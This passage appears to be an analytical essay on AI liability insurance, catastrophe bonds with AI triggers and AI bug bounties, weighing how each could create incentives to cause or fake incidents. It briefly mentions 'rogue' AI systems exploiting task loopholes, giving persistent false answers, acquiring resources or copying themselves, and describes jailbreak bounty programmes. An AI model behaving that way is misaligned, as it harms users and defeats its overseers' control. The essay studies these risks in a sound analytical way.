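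A user could probably provoke a chatbot into some kinds of compensable harm, since repeated attempts can cheaply produce a shocking answer. Profiting from that answer is harder, because damages normally only compensate for a real loss. The user would have to fake or exaggerate a loss, or find a law that awards a set sum without proof of one. US copyright law allows such awards for registered works, so a novelist might coax a chatbot into reproducing a chapter and then sue. The developer could reply that the novelist had asked for the copy, and it might find thousands of attempts from the same account in its logs.

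Some insurers might still settle a doubtful claim because a trial would cost more. Suppose staging and filing a claim costs $1,200, and an insurer sometimes settles for $20,000. Ignoring any penalty for fraud, the claimant profits on average if more than 6% of such claims succeed. An insurer that contests every doubtful claim spends more on each trial than it would on a settlement, but it discourages later claimants.

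Liability insurance adds little to the incentive to cause an incident when the developer is wealthy, because people would sue it even if it were uninsured. Insurance matters more for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model, because the insurance payout may be the only money worth suing for.

### When insurers reduce harm

Trout argues that the effect of insurance on safety depends on how careful a company would be without it. If the company already bore the full cost of its accidents, insurance could only make it less careful. If it was ignoring part of the cost, an insurer's inspections and prices might improve safety more than moral hazard reduces it. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

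A company that cannot pay for all the damage it might do ignores part of the cost. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the company can lose only $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $100 million to society but only $5 million to the company, so the company would not spend $20 million on it. If the law required full cover and the insurer could verify the precaution, taking it would cut the premium by about $100 million, and the company would do so. The company would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay $200 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

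Trout originally thought this was the main problem with frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, but he changed his mind after looking at their finances. He estimates that a company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves. He was less sure about Anthropic in 2025, but it is now worth far more. A large enough disaster would still bankrupt any of them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Insurers couldn't pay for that either, even if they passed some of the risk to investors.

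Trout thinks other pressures on developers matter more. They are racing to release products, and their competitors can copy much of their safety research. They also share a reputation, so one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant turned it against the nuclear industry.

Competition among insurers partly determines whether they correct any of this. If one insurer pays for research that makes its customers safer, rivals that did not pay for it can offer those customers lower premiums. In a new market, insurers also tend to underprice to win business, then learn the real risk from claims. A single insurer would keep the benefit of its research. But courts often judge negligence by an industry's usual practice, so a better safeguard could make all of the insurer's customers look negligent, and it might prefer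 that nobody develop one. Trout proposes to reduce this problem by making developers liable for certain disasters whether or not they were careless.

Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might prove negligence. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts that this makes further attacks more likely. He thinks only laws that require disclosure and assign liability clearly can prevent it.

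### Evidence from other kinds of insurance

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers formed after a 1957 law required plants to carry insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports. Its premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a 1975 government study estimated one in 20,000 years. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure.

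This is better evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster than that they can prevent one. The pool was already insuring reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and Trout admits it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without the pool. The estimate of once in 400 years also comes from a 1981 study, so the insurers may have learned from Three Mile Island, which the government's researchers could not have known about.

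Research on driving supports his point about monitoring. One study he cites found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Those drivers had volunteered, so others might respond less. Insurance against frequent small pollution leaks has sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic leaks seems to have made them safer.

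Sceptics point to cyber insurance. As CSIS recounts, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and had done little to make their customers more secure. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, because the technology changes quickly and insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

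Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. AI should be easier to test than a nuclear plant, since an insurer can hire people to attack a model at little cost. Even an insurer that can't judge a developer's safeguards can charge more as the developer deploys its models more widely, which would discourage reckless expansion.

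He also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, claims on US cyber policies came to only 32.4% of premiums. This doesn't refute the sceptics, because an insurer can profit by excluding the worst losses and leaving its customers as vulnerable as before. His argument about testing is stronger, but it assumes that developers will give insurers enough access to test models properly before release.

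### A narrow mandate for the largest developers

Trout wants the law to require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need roughly $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and the insurer could not exclude those events. A developer could not use a "captive", an insurance company that it owns. With a captive, the developer would still bear the losses, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect it.

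He thinks a broader mandate would achieve less. If thousands of companies each needed $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents, insurers would give each one little attention and wait for claims to come in. Waiting would be too dangerous for insurers if they had $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers.

Insurers told Trout that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A 20% discount for good safety practices would then save the developer $40 million a year, which would matter little to a company valued at $1.5 trillion. If the law stopped uninsured developers from operating, the insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover. But an insurer with only four or five customers may be reluctant to refuse cover and lose one of them.

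### An insurer owned by the AI companies

Trout doubts that any commercial insurer would offer much more than $500 million of this cover, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Trout and colleagues, including staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, also suggest a mutual for frontier developers.

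A mutual insurer would change who gains from preventing an accident. Suppose five developers own one in equal shares, and an accident at one of them costs the mutual $2 billion. Each member eventually pays $400 million through higher premiums or smaller refunds. With an ordinary insurer, a rival would pay nothing and might earn $300 million from customers who left the company at fault. As a member of the mutual, that rival would lose $100 million overall, so it would have a reason to inspect the other members, share safety research with them and vote for stricter conditions.

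The developer at fault also pays only a fifth of the claim, so it has less reason to be careful unless the mutual charges riskier members more. An industry can discipline its own members, as nuclear operators showed after Three Mile Island, when they set up a mutual and a separate body to oversee safety. The safety body once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

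AI companies may find this harder. Inspectors from a rival could learn valuable secrets. A member that expected to win $500 million of business from another's accident would still gain overall. Competition law limits how far rivals may cooperate, although US insurers are exempt from much of it. Members would also share an interest in keeping accidents quiet, since an accident that nobody hears about produces no claims. A mutual would therefore work much better alongside laws that require developers to report incidents.

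Friedman proposes making developers monitor one another without an insurer. If one company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest, and riskier companies would pay more. The company at fault would normally lose everything first, so it would have little reason to be careless. Nuclear operators have had a similar duty to pay for one another's accidents since 1975, but they did not form a mutual until after Three Mile Island. This suggests that companies respond less to a payment they may never have to make than to a premium they owe every year.

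### When a policy would work like a naked swap

Liability insurance could give a developer a reason to cause an incident if it paid more than the developer lost. A developer with three policies that each paid the same $200 million liability in full would collect $600 million, a profit of $400 million. Insurers usually prevent this with clauses that split a claim among them. A hospital could also profit from a chatbot's mistake if it collected from both its own insurer and the developer's. To prevent this, an insurer that pays a customer normally takes over the customer's right to sue.

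A fixed payout would be harder to police. Munich Re's AI policy, aiSure, pays if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. This is ordinary insurance if the payout is limited to what the customer loses. But suppose a policy paid a fixed $5 million whenever a model's error rate rose above 5%, and errors at that rate would cost the customer only $1 million. A customer whose model had a 4.9% error rate could gain $4 million, after its losses, by feeding the model slightly worse data.

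Outsiders are the greatest danger. If an investor bought a policy that paid $200 million when a particular developer became liable for an accident, the investor would have a naked position on that accident. Insurable interest rules would normally make such a policy invalid, but the parties could write the same terms as a derivative, as the banks did with CDS. The investor could then offer an engineer several million dollars to switch off a safeguard. This would resemble GSO's offer to Hovnanian, except that the engineer would have no right to do what the investor was paying for.

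## Catastrophe bonds that pay on an AI disaster

After Hurricane Andrew did $27 billion of damage to Florida and the Gulf Coast in 1992, American insurers sought money from outside their industry. Since 1997 they have raised some of it through catastrophe bonds, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). At the end of June 2026 investors held $65.6 billion of these bonds, mostly covering natural disasters (Artemis' *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q2 2026* (2026)). Nobody seems to have issued one for AI, but two groups of researchers have proposed how one could work.

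### How the money moves

In November 2010 the insurer American Family wanted protection against a very bad year of tornadoes and thunderstorms. It set up a separate company, Mariah Re, which raised $100 million from investors and immediately put the money into US Treasury securities (*Catastrophe Bonds*, Conversable Economist blog, 2018).

In a bond like this, the insurer is the sponsor and pays the separate company a regular premium, which the company passes on to investors as part of their interest, or coupon. If no disaster meets the bond's trigger before the bond matures, investors get their money back. If one does, the company sells Treasuries to pay the sponsor, and investors lose that amount.

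The money is set aside before any disaster, so the sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether anyone can pay. But this makes the cover expensive. A bond ties up a dollar for every dollar of cover, whereas an ordinary insurer can back many policies with the same capital because few of them will lead to claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

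### A bond priced by a safety index

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, want AI developers to sponsor catastrophe bonds. They assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors demand a much higher return than 2%, because they might lose everything and because the 2% is a guess. Reti and Weil therefore add four to six times the expected loss to the original 2%, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%.

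They think a leading developer could afford about $10 million a year. Five developers would together pay $50 million a year, enough for $500 million of cover at a yearly rate of 10%, or roughly $350 million at 14%. An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would score each developer's safety practices, and those with worse scores would pay more. Developers would also have to publish measures of their risks and allow outside audits.

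Like an insurer's discount for good safety practices, the index would give developers little financial incentive at this size. A developer paying a 10% coupon gets $100 million of cover for $10 million a year. If a bad score raised the coupon to 14%, the same cover would cost only $4 million more a year. Reti and Weil expect the market to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even then the difference would be at most $40 million a year for each of five developers. The audits and disclosure might well improve safety more than the difference in price would.

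The cover is also small compared with the disasters it is meant for. Trout and colleagues estimate that the direct loss of life and property on 11 September 2001 was about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, more than a hundred times $500 million.

### Bonds whose issuers define the bad event

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) addresses harm from today's AI systems. The payout event is a bad outcome of "rogue" behaviour, meaning that a system has departed from its stated objectives or safety policies and harmed or seriously misled someone. For example, it might have exploited a loophole in its task or kept giving confident false answers where accuracy mattered. Each developer defines its own payout event before selling the bond, and the money goes to victims. Investors who find the definition vague or too easy to meet can demand a higher yield or refuse to buy.

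Their model gives the yield. An investor with $1 can buy a safe asset that returns *r*, or a bond that returns *R* unless the payout event happens, in which case it returns nothing. The AI system's effect on the world is a number *Z*, negative if the effect is harmful, and the bond pays victims if *Z* is at or below a threshold *τ*. Investors think *Z* follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with average *μ* and spread *s*, so they believe the chance of a payout is

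*p* = 1 / (1 + exp((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*))

If *a* measures how much investors dislike risk, they are indifferent between the two assets when

*R* − *r* = (1/*a*) ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* exp(*ar*))]

Suppose the safe asset returns 4%, so *r* = 1.04, and *a* = 2. A 2% chance of a payout then requires an extra yield of 7.7 percentage points, and a 1% chance requires 3.7. If the chance is above about 12.5%, no yield is high enough and the bond can't be sold.

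A developer can lower the yield it pays by making the system safer, which raises *μ*, or by explaining the system better, which lowers *s*. If *p* starts at 2%, a 15% cut in *s* lowers it to about 1%. This assumes that disclosure makes investors more certain without making them more pessimistic, but an honest audit could easily make them both. Since *p* is only what investors believe, a developer also pays less if its system merely looks safer.

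### Who gains from the disaster

Bond investors lose money if the disaster happens, just as protection sellers lose money if a borrower defaults. Protection sellers sometimes paid to prevent a default, but bond investors have less reason to step in because the loss is split among them. With $500 million at stake and an expected annual loss of 2%, they lose an average of $10 million a year in total, and a fund holding $10 million of the bonds loses $200,000, so no single fund would spend much on preventing accidents at someone else's laboratory.

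Whether a sponsor can profit from a disaster depends on the bond's trigger. If the bond pays only what the sponsor has lost, the sponsor can't profit, though it may become careless. Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) points out that an insurer with a bond in place may relax its standards for selling policies and checking claims. A bond with a parametric trigger pays according to a measurement, such as wind speed, so the payout can exceed the loss. A developer that lost $100 million in an incident and collected $500 million from such a bond would gain $400 million.

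For a large developer, a fall in the share price would usually cancel that gain. A company worth $1.5 trillion loses $600 million if its shares fall by 0.04%, so it would be foolish to cause a public disaster for the sake of the bond. The more realistic danger is an event that meets the trigger but does hardly any damage. Reti and Weil's example of a measured trigger is an AI system gaining access, on its own, to more than a set amount of resources. A struggling developer could let this happen during one of its own tests and call it an accident. Paying only victims, as Papyshev and colleagues propose, would remove the temptation.

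Employees and outsiders can't collect on the bond, but they could collect on a swap with the same trigger, like the swaps the World Bank bought alongside its pandemic bonds in 2017.

### Court awards, measurements and industry losses

Almost 78% of the catastrophe bond cover issued so far in 2026 pays on the sponsor's actual loss, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026). For an AI developer, that loss would mostly be damages awarded by a court. Reti and Weil compare a court trigger with two alternatives, a measured event and total AI losses across the industry.

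| Trigger | Match with the developer's loss | Speed | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court awards | Close | Probably years | The developer and the claimants together |
| Measured event | Loose | Days or weeks | Anyone who can stage the event or alter the record |
| Industry-wide losses | Loose | Months or more | Whoever decides which losses count as AI losses |

The developer could manipulate a trigger based on court-awarded damages, because it is one of the two parties to the case. Suppose the victims would settle for $100 million and the bond covers damages of up to $500 million. The developer could put up a weak defence, let the court award $500 million, and get some of it back from the claimants through a side deal. This would be close to what GSO arranged with Hovnanian. If private settlements didn't count towards the trigger, investors could keep the bond from paying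 out by offering the claimants a little extra to settle. The bond would need to specify how it treats settlements and give investors a right to contest the claim.

People have already tampered with the measurements that trigger payouts. US federal crop insurance pays some farmers when rainfall is lower than usual. In 2016 and 2017, two Colorado farmers and others covered rain gauges, filled them with silicone or cut their wires. Some of the gauges belonged to the national weather agency. The two men agreed to pay over $6.5 million and received prison sentences of two and six months, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado. An AI developer would often own the equivalent of the rain gauge, since the best record of what its model did is in its own logs.

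Even without cheating, the measurement that triggers a bond can also fail to match the loss, a problem known as basis risk. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites the CrowdStrike incident, the 2024 software failure that crashed computers around the world, as an example. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to basis risk. A bond could pay when a provider has an outage, withdraws a model or returns to an older version, but these events may not match insurers' losses.

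A bond that paid out when a model was withdrawn would have paid when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The developer can easily cause this event, but that might be good, because a payout would make it cheaper to withdraw a dangerous model. Investors would charge for this, and a developer might withdraw a model that was merely selling badly.

The industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but Reti and Weil accept that it could weaken each developer's reason to be careful. It also creates naked positions. Suppose five developers each have a $100 million bond that pays if AI causes more than $10 billion of losses in a year. If one of them causes a disaster that large, the other four collect $100 million each, even though it may have cost them nothing. Insurers can use this kind of trigger for hurricanes because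 they can't cause them.

Reti and Weil also suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move the investors' money into escrow, and the developer would receive it only after a court confirmed liability. This is the best of their designs for preventing sabotage, because staging a harmless event earns nothing. Victims would still wait as long as with a court trigger alone.

### Investors who also bet against technology shares

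Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market much. But an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares just as the bonds lost their value. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by shorting technology shares while collecting the coupon.

An investor who owns the bonds and has sold shares short profits from a disaster if the shares lose more value, in dollars, than the bonds do. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of AI bonds and has sold $100 million of shares short. The table ignores fees and the coupons the fund would have received later.

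| Fall in share prices | Profit if the bonds lose everything | Profit if the trigger is not met |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$5 million | $5 million |
| 10% | $0 | $10 million |
| 30% | $20 million | $30 million |

The fund breaks even on a disaster that lowers prices by 10% and profits if they fall further, because it can't lose more than $10 million on the bonds. It does best if the disaster falls just short of the trigger. The fund therefore has a strong reason to argue that the trigger wasn't met, even if it would never consider causing the disaster.

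The bonds still make the fund less dangerous than an ordinary short seller. In the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*, the profit on the short sale is *N* and the loss on the bonds is *L*, so a fund without the bonds would gain $10 million more from any disaster that met the trigger. But the bonds also pay 12%, or $1.2 million a year, which helps the fund pay to borrow the shares and keep the short position open for longer.

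### Pandemic bonds that paid late

Nobody seems to have manipulated the World Bank's pandemic bonds, but they paid out too late to do what their designers had promised. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of swaps so that money would reach the world's poorest countries early in an outbreak. Donors paid the premiums. The safer bonds paid investors 6.9% above a benchmark interest rate and the riskier ones 11.5%, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

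An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people, but the pandemic bonds paid nothing. *The devil's in the detail*, a review of pandemic financing, explains that they would have paid $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths, but only if at least 20 people had died in a second country. Neighbouring Uganda recorded only a few deaths. Before buying, investors had asked whether bodies carried across a border would count, which was a sensible question because a handful of death certificates could have decided the payment.

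For a coronavirus, the terms required a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases. AIR Worldwide, the firm responsible for checking the figures, reported on 16 April 2020 that Covid-19 had met all these conditions. By then, almost 150,000 people had died, and more than five weeks had passed since the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

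The Bank then received the maximum of $195.84 million, for which donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The purpose of the cover was to provide money quickly rather than to return more than the premiums, because delay makes an epidemic much more expensive to fight. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the monthly cost of an effective response rose from $5 million to $71 million within three months. The Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020.

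Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, said the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors would otherwise have wanted even higher coupons. Some of these features would also protect an AI bond from manipulation. Several conditions are harder to fake than one, an outside firm is harder to corrupt than the sponsor, and a waiting period allows time to investigate. But each makes the bond less useful to people who need the money the week after an attack on the power grid.

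### Whether investors know enough to set a price

Investors ordered about twice as many pandemic bonds as the World Bank was selling. Yet Dirk Schmelzer, whose firm bought some, said that investors who were used to property claims had never studied how the World Health Organization responds to outbreaks. Strong demand therefore doesn't prove that buyers have judged the risk well.

Weak demand is just as hard to interpret. Reti and Weil say that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares. Even a successful sale would leave the risk unclear. A 12% coupon could mean investors expect to lose 4% a year and want twice that on top for taking the risk, or expect to lose 1.7% and want six times that.

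Like insurers, bond investors have no long record of AI losses, and they know far less about the systems than the developers do. Trout and colleagues conclude that a bond can't replace setting standards and inspecting developers, because investors can't price a bond sensibly until someone has done both.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that investors don't need to understand AI if they can compare audited ratings. They admit that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and can only certify that a developer manages its risks well. They would also assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. This is sensible, because before 2008 issuers of subprime mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Rotation makes auditors more honest, but they still wouldn't know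 how often a well-managed laboratory has a catastrophe.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and makes insurers estimate what they would lose. Their estimates for an attack on nuclear plants totalled more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI would give bond investors an estimate of how large a loss might be, but they would still have to guess how likely it was.

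### Disasters too large to profit from

One reader of Reti and Weil's article objected that the catastrophes people really worry about would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". If that is right, the bonds are useless against the worst disasters, but nobody would cause one for money either, since they could never collect or spend the payout.

Covid-19 shows that a disaster would have to be extremely large to stop these contracts from paying. The pandemic killed millions of people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds still paid out, and the recipients had all the money by the end of September 2020. Catastrophe bonds are more likely than most contracts to pay after a disaster, because a separate company already holds the money, invested in government debt. Payouts on bets and short sales depend on exchanges and brokers, but those also kept working in 2020.

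The risk of dying in the disaster might deter a saboteur earlier. Suppose a saboteur expects $1 million and values their own life at $10 million, the figure used for each death in Manifold's question on AI losses. A 10% chance of dying would cancel the whole payout. If everyone in the United States faced the same risk, that would mean about 34 million deaths. With a $100 million payout, the same calculation never cancels the gain, though it becomes unrealistic at high risks because few people would accept near-certain death for any amount of money. For payouts of that size, the main deterrent would be the collapse of the banks or the currency.

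So for a small payout, the claim starts to hold when a disaster kills tens of millions of people in the saboteur's own country, and for a large payout, somewhere near the collapse of the financial system. It fails for almost every disaster that an AI bond would cover. Even beyond that scale it can fail, because a saboteur who knows the date can leave the danger zone, and a short seller can take the profit at the first alarm, while the markets are still open.

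A saboteur might also aim for an event just large enough to trigger the payout and cause a far larger one. A cyberattack that spreads by itself, or an AI system that copies itself to other computers, could go much further than planned. Money would be worthless after a true catastrophe, but that would not deter a saboteur who did not expect to cause one.

Investors have no reason to demand a higher coupon for a disaster that would kill them, so the coupon would reflect only the disasters they expect to survive. Reti and Weil hope that variable pricing would also reduce the risk of human extinction, but it would do so only if the safety index happened to reward precautions that prevent both kinds of disaster.

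## Bounties paid for finding or reporting AI failures

Unlike a catastrophe bond, which pays after an AI system has done great damage, a bounty can reward someone for showing the developer a weakness even if it never hurts anyone. Claimants buy nothing in advance and risk only their time. A researcher who estimates a one in ten chance of earning $35,000 can sensibly put up to $3,500 worth of work into the search.

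A bounty also gives people who find a fault an alternative to more harmful uses of that knowledge. A generous one might have persuaded MedSec to take its findings to St. Jude Medical instead of to a short seller. But someone motivated only by money would not report a fault for $35,000 if they could make $300,000 by exploiting it.

### What AI developers pay for

A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its developer has tried to block. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions, and pays more if the answers are detailed and accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five test questions with a single prompt. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

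OpenAI and Google leave jailbreaks out of their public programmes. OpenAI's programme, which opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), mainly covers the misuse of AI agents, such as an attacker taking control of someone else's agent. That attack has to work at least half the time to earn a reward. Google's programme, announced in October 2025, covers attacks that change a user's account, leak data or copy a model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google doesn't think bounties suit problems with the content of a model's answers. This is reasonable for minor problems, since almost any patient user can get a chatbot to give an embarrassing answer.

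| Programme | What earns the top reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | A serious and repeatable way to abuse a product | $7,500 |

*Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports Google's $30,000 maximum, which includes bonuses, and *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* (Briefly) reports OpenAI's $7,500 figure. These are small sums for the companies. By October 2025, Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for reports on its AI products.

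Developers try to keep the testing away from other users. Anthropic gives accepted researchers free access to a version of its model set aside for this work. An earlier programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released. Researchers looking for ordinary software flaws may have to test live systems, so Anthropic tells them to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists. They may not attack other people's accounts or keep any data they come across.

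Both companies make participants in their jailbreak programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants need its permission to reveal even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak might also work on other companies' models. But it means a developer could pay for dozens of serious reports a year without its customers, insurers or regulators hearing of them. Bounties therefore do little to show outsiders which laboratory is becoming more dangerous.

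### Rat tails and cobras

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, worried about plague, offered a few cents for every rat tail brought to a police station. The historian Michael Vann, interviewed in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Franceschini, 2020), found the official counts in a French archive. They rose from a few hundred dead rats a day to more than 20,000 on the busiest day. After three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from the surrounding region.

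A tail proved that someone had caught a rat, but not that the rat was dead or had come from Hanoi's sewers. If officials had demanded whole rats, people would have stopped releasing the ones they caught, but farming rats would still have been profitable for anyone who could raise one for less than the reward.

An AI developer's bounty could fail in similar ways if people could easily create flaws or convincing false reports of them. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may reject theoretical reports written by AI. It pays only the first person to report a flaw. It also makes a single payment for several flaws with the same cause, so that a researcher can't split one discovery into several reports and be paid for each.

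The better-known story about cobras in British India has much weaker support. In the usual version, people bred cobras to collect a government bounty, then released them when the government ended it. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story to an 1873 newspaper report, which mentioned an allegation of breeding but expressed doubt about it. In 1877, officials in Bombay argued against higher rewards because they might encourage breeding, but naturalists whom the officials consulted ten years later thought breeding "highly improbable".

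The society, which rescues snakes, found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Some breeding could have gone unrecorded, but the rat story is much better documented, so there is no good reason to use the cobra story as evidence.

### A stolen report and a disguised ransom

HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, including Anthropic. In 2022 one of its employees copied researchers' reports of flaws and sent them to the affected companies under the name "rzlr", hoping for a second reward. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. Some of them paid, according to Vice's *Bug Bounty Platforms Employee Abused Internal Access to Steal Bounties*.

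A customer noticed that one of these reports closely resembled an earlier one and warned HackerOne, which cut off the employee's access within 24 hours and fired them a week later.

This employee made money from flaws without creating any. A bounty pays for information, which anyone who can read the reports could steal. The fraud did little direct harm to the companies' users, but researchers may stop reporting flaws if they think someone will steal their work.

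In a more serious case, intruders got into the private code of the ride-hailing company Uber in October 2016, found log-in keys there and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme. In return, they agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*). The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but the company did not tell the commission about this one for more than a year.

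A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025)). An appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026 (MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026)). One of the intruders had pleaded guilty in 2019.

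Uber's payment was closer to a ransom than a bounty, because the intruders had already taken the data. If companies pay people in that position, anyone who finds a flaw has a reason to take data before reporting it. Anthropic forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of revealing a flaw, and its promise not to sue them doesn't cover threats. Such rules restrain researchers, but Uber also broke the rules, and punishing that took a criminal case.

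### Planting a flaw for a friend to find

An employee could plant a flaw, tell a friend where to look and share the reward. In the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*, the added probability *d* is close to 1 because the friend knows exactly what to report. The cost *c* is close to zero for someone who writes the code anyway. With an equal split of a $35,000 reward and a $400,000 job to lose, the employee profits on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 4%.

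For ordinary software, the chance of being caught is probably higher than that. Colleagues usually review new code, and the company's records show who wrote each line. The friend also has to collect the money, which gives investigators a second person to trace. Anthropic refuses to pay for compromises that involve an insider, but it can apply that rule only if it discovers the insider's role. A weakness planted in a model's safeguards may be harder to trace, because safeguards can fail for reasons that nobody fully understands.

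Telling a friend about an existing flaw is easier and safer for the employee than planting one. The employee leaves no suspicious code behind, and the friend's discovery looks like any other. The company loses the reward money but may fix the flaw sooner. Planting a flaw is much worse, because criminals might find it before the friend reports it.

No case of either kind at an AI developer seems to be publicly known. A developer can make both less likely by keeping the people who build its safeguards out of reward decisions and by checking whether regular claimants have links to its staff.

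### Whistleblowers who receive a share of the money

US law rewards some whistleblowers with a share of the money the government recovers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can usually receive 15% to 30%. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

These rewards do seem to encourage people to disclose information. In a 2010 study of large corporate frauds, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees had exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries.

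But a reward set as a share of the fraud's cost grows with the fraud, so it can be profitable to wait. Suppose a fraud has cost the government $10 million and costs it another $5 million each year, and the whistleblower would receive 20% of the total. Reporting now earns $2 million, while reporting in a year earns $3 million. Waiting pays more on average if the chance that someone else reports first is less than one in three. Once the fraud has reached $30 million, another year raises the reward only from $6 million to $7 million, so waiting pays more only if that chance is less than one in seven.

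Whistleblower laws give people some reasons to report fraud early and not to take part in it. Under the False Claims Act, once someone has filed a case, others generally can't bring the same one. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. In 2015 it paid a former investment firm employee more than $325,000 and said the award would have been larger if the person had come forward sooner. Under the False Claims Act, courts can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a whistleblower convicted for their part in it gets nothing.

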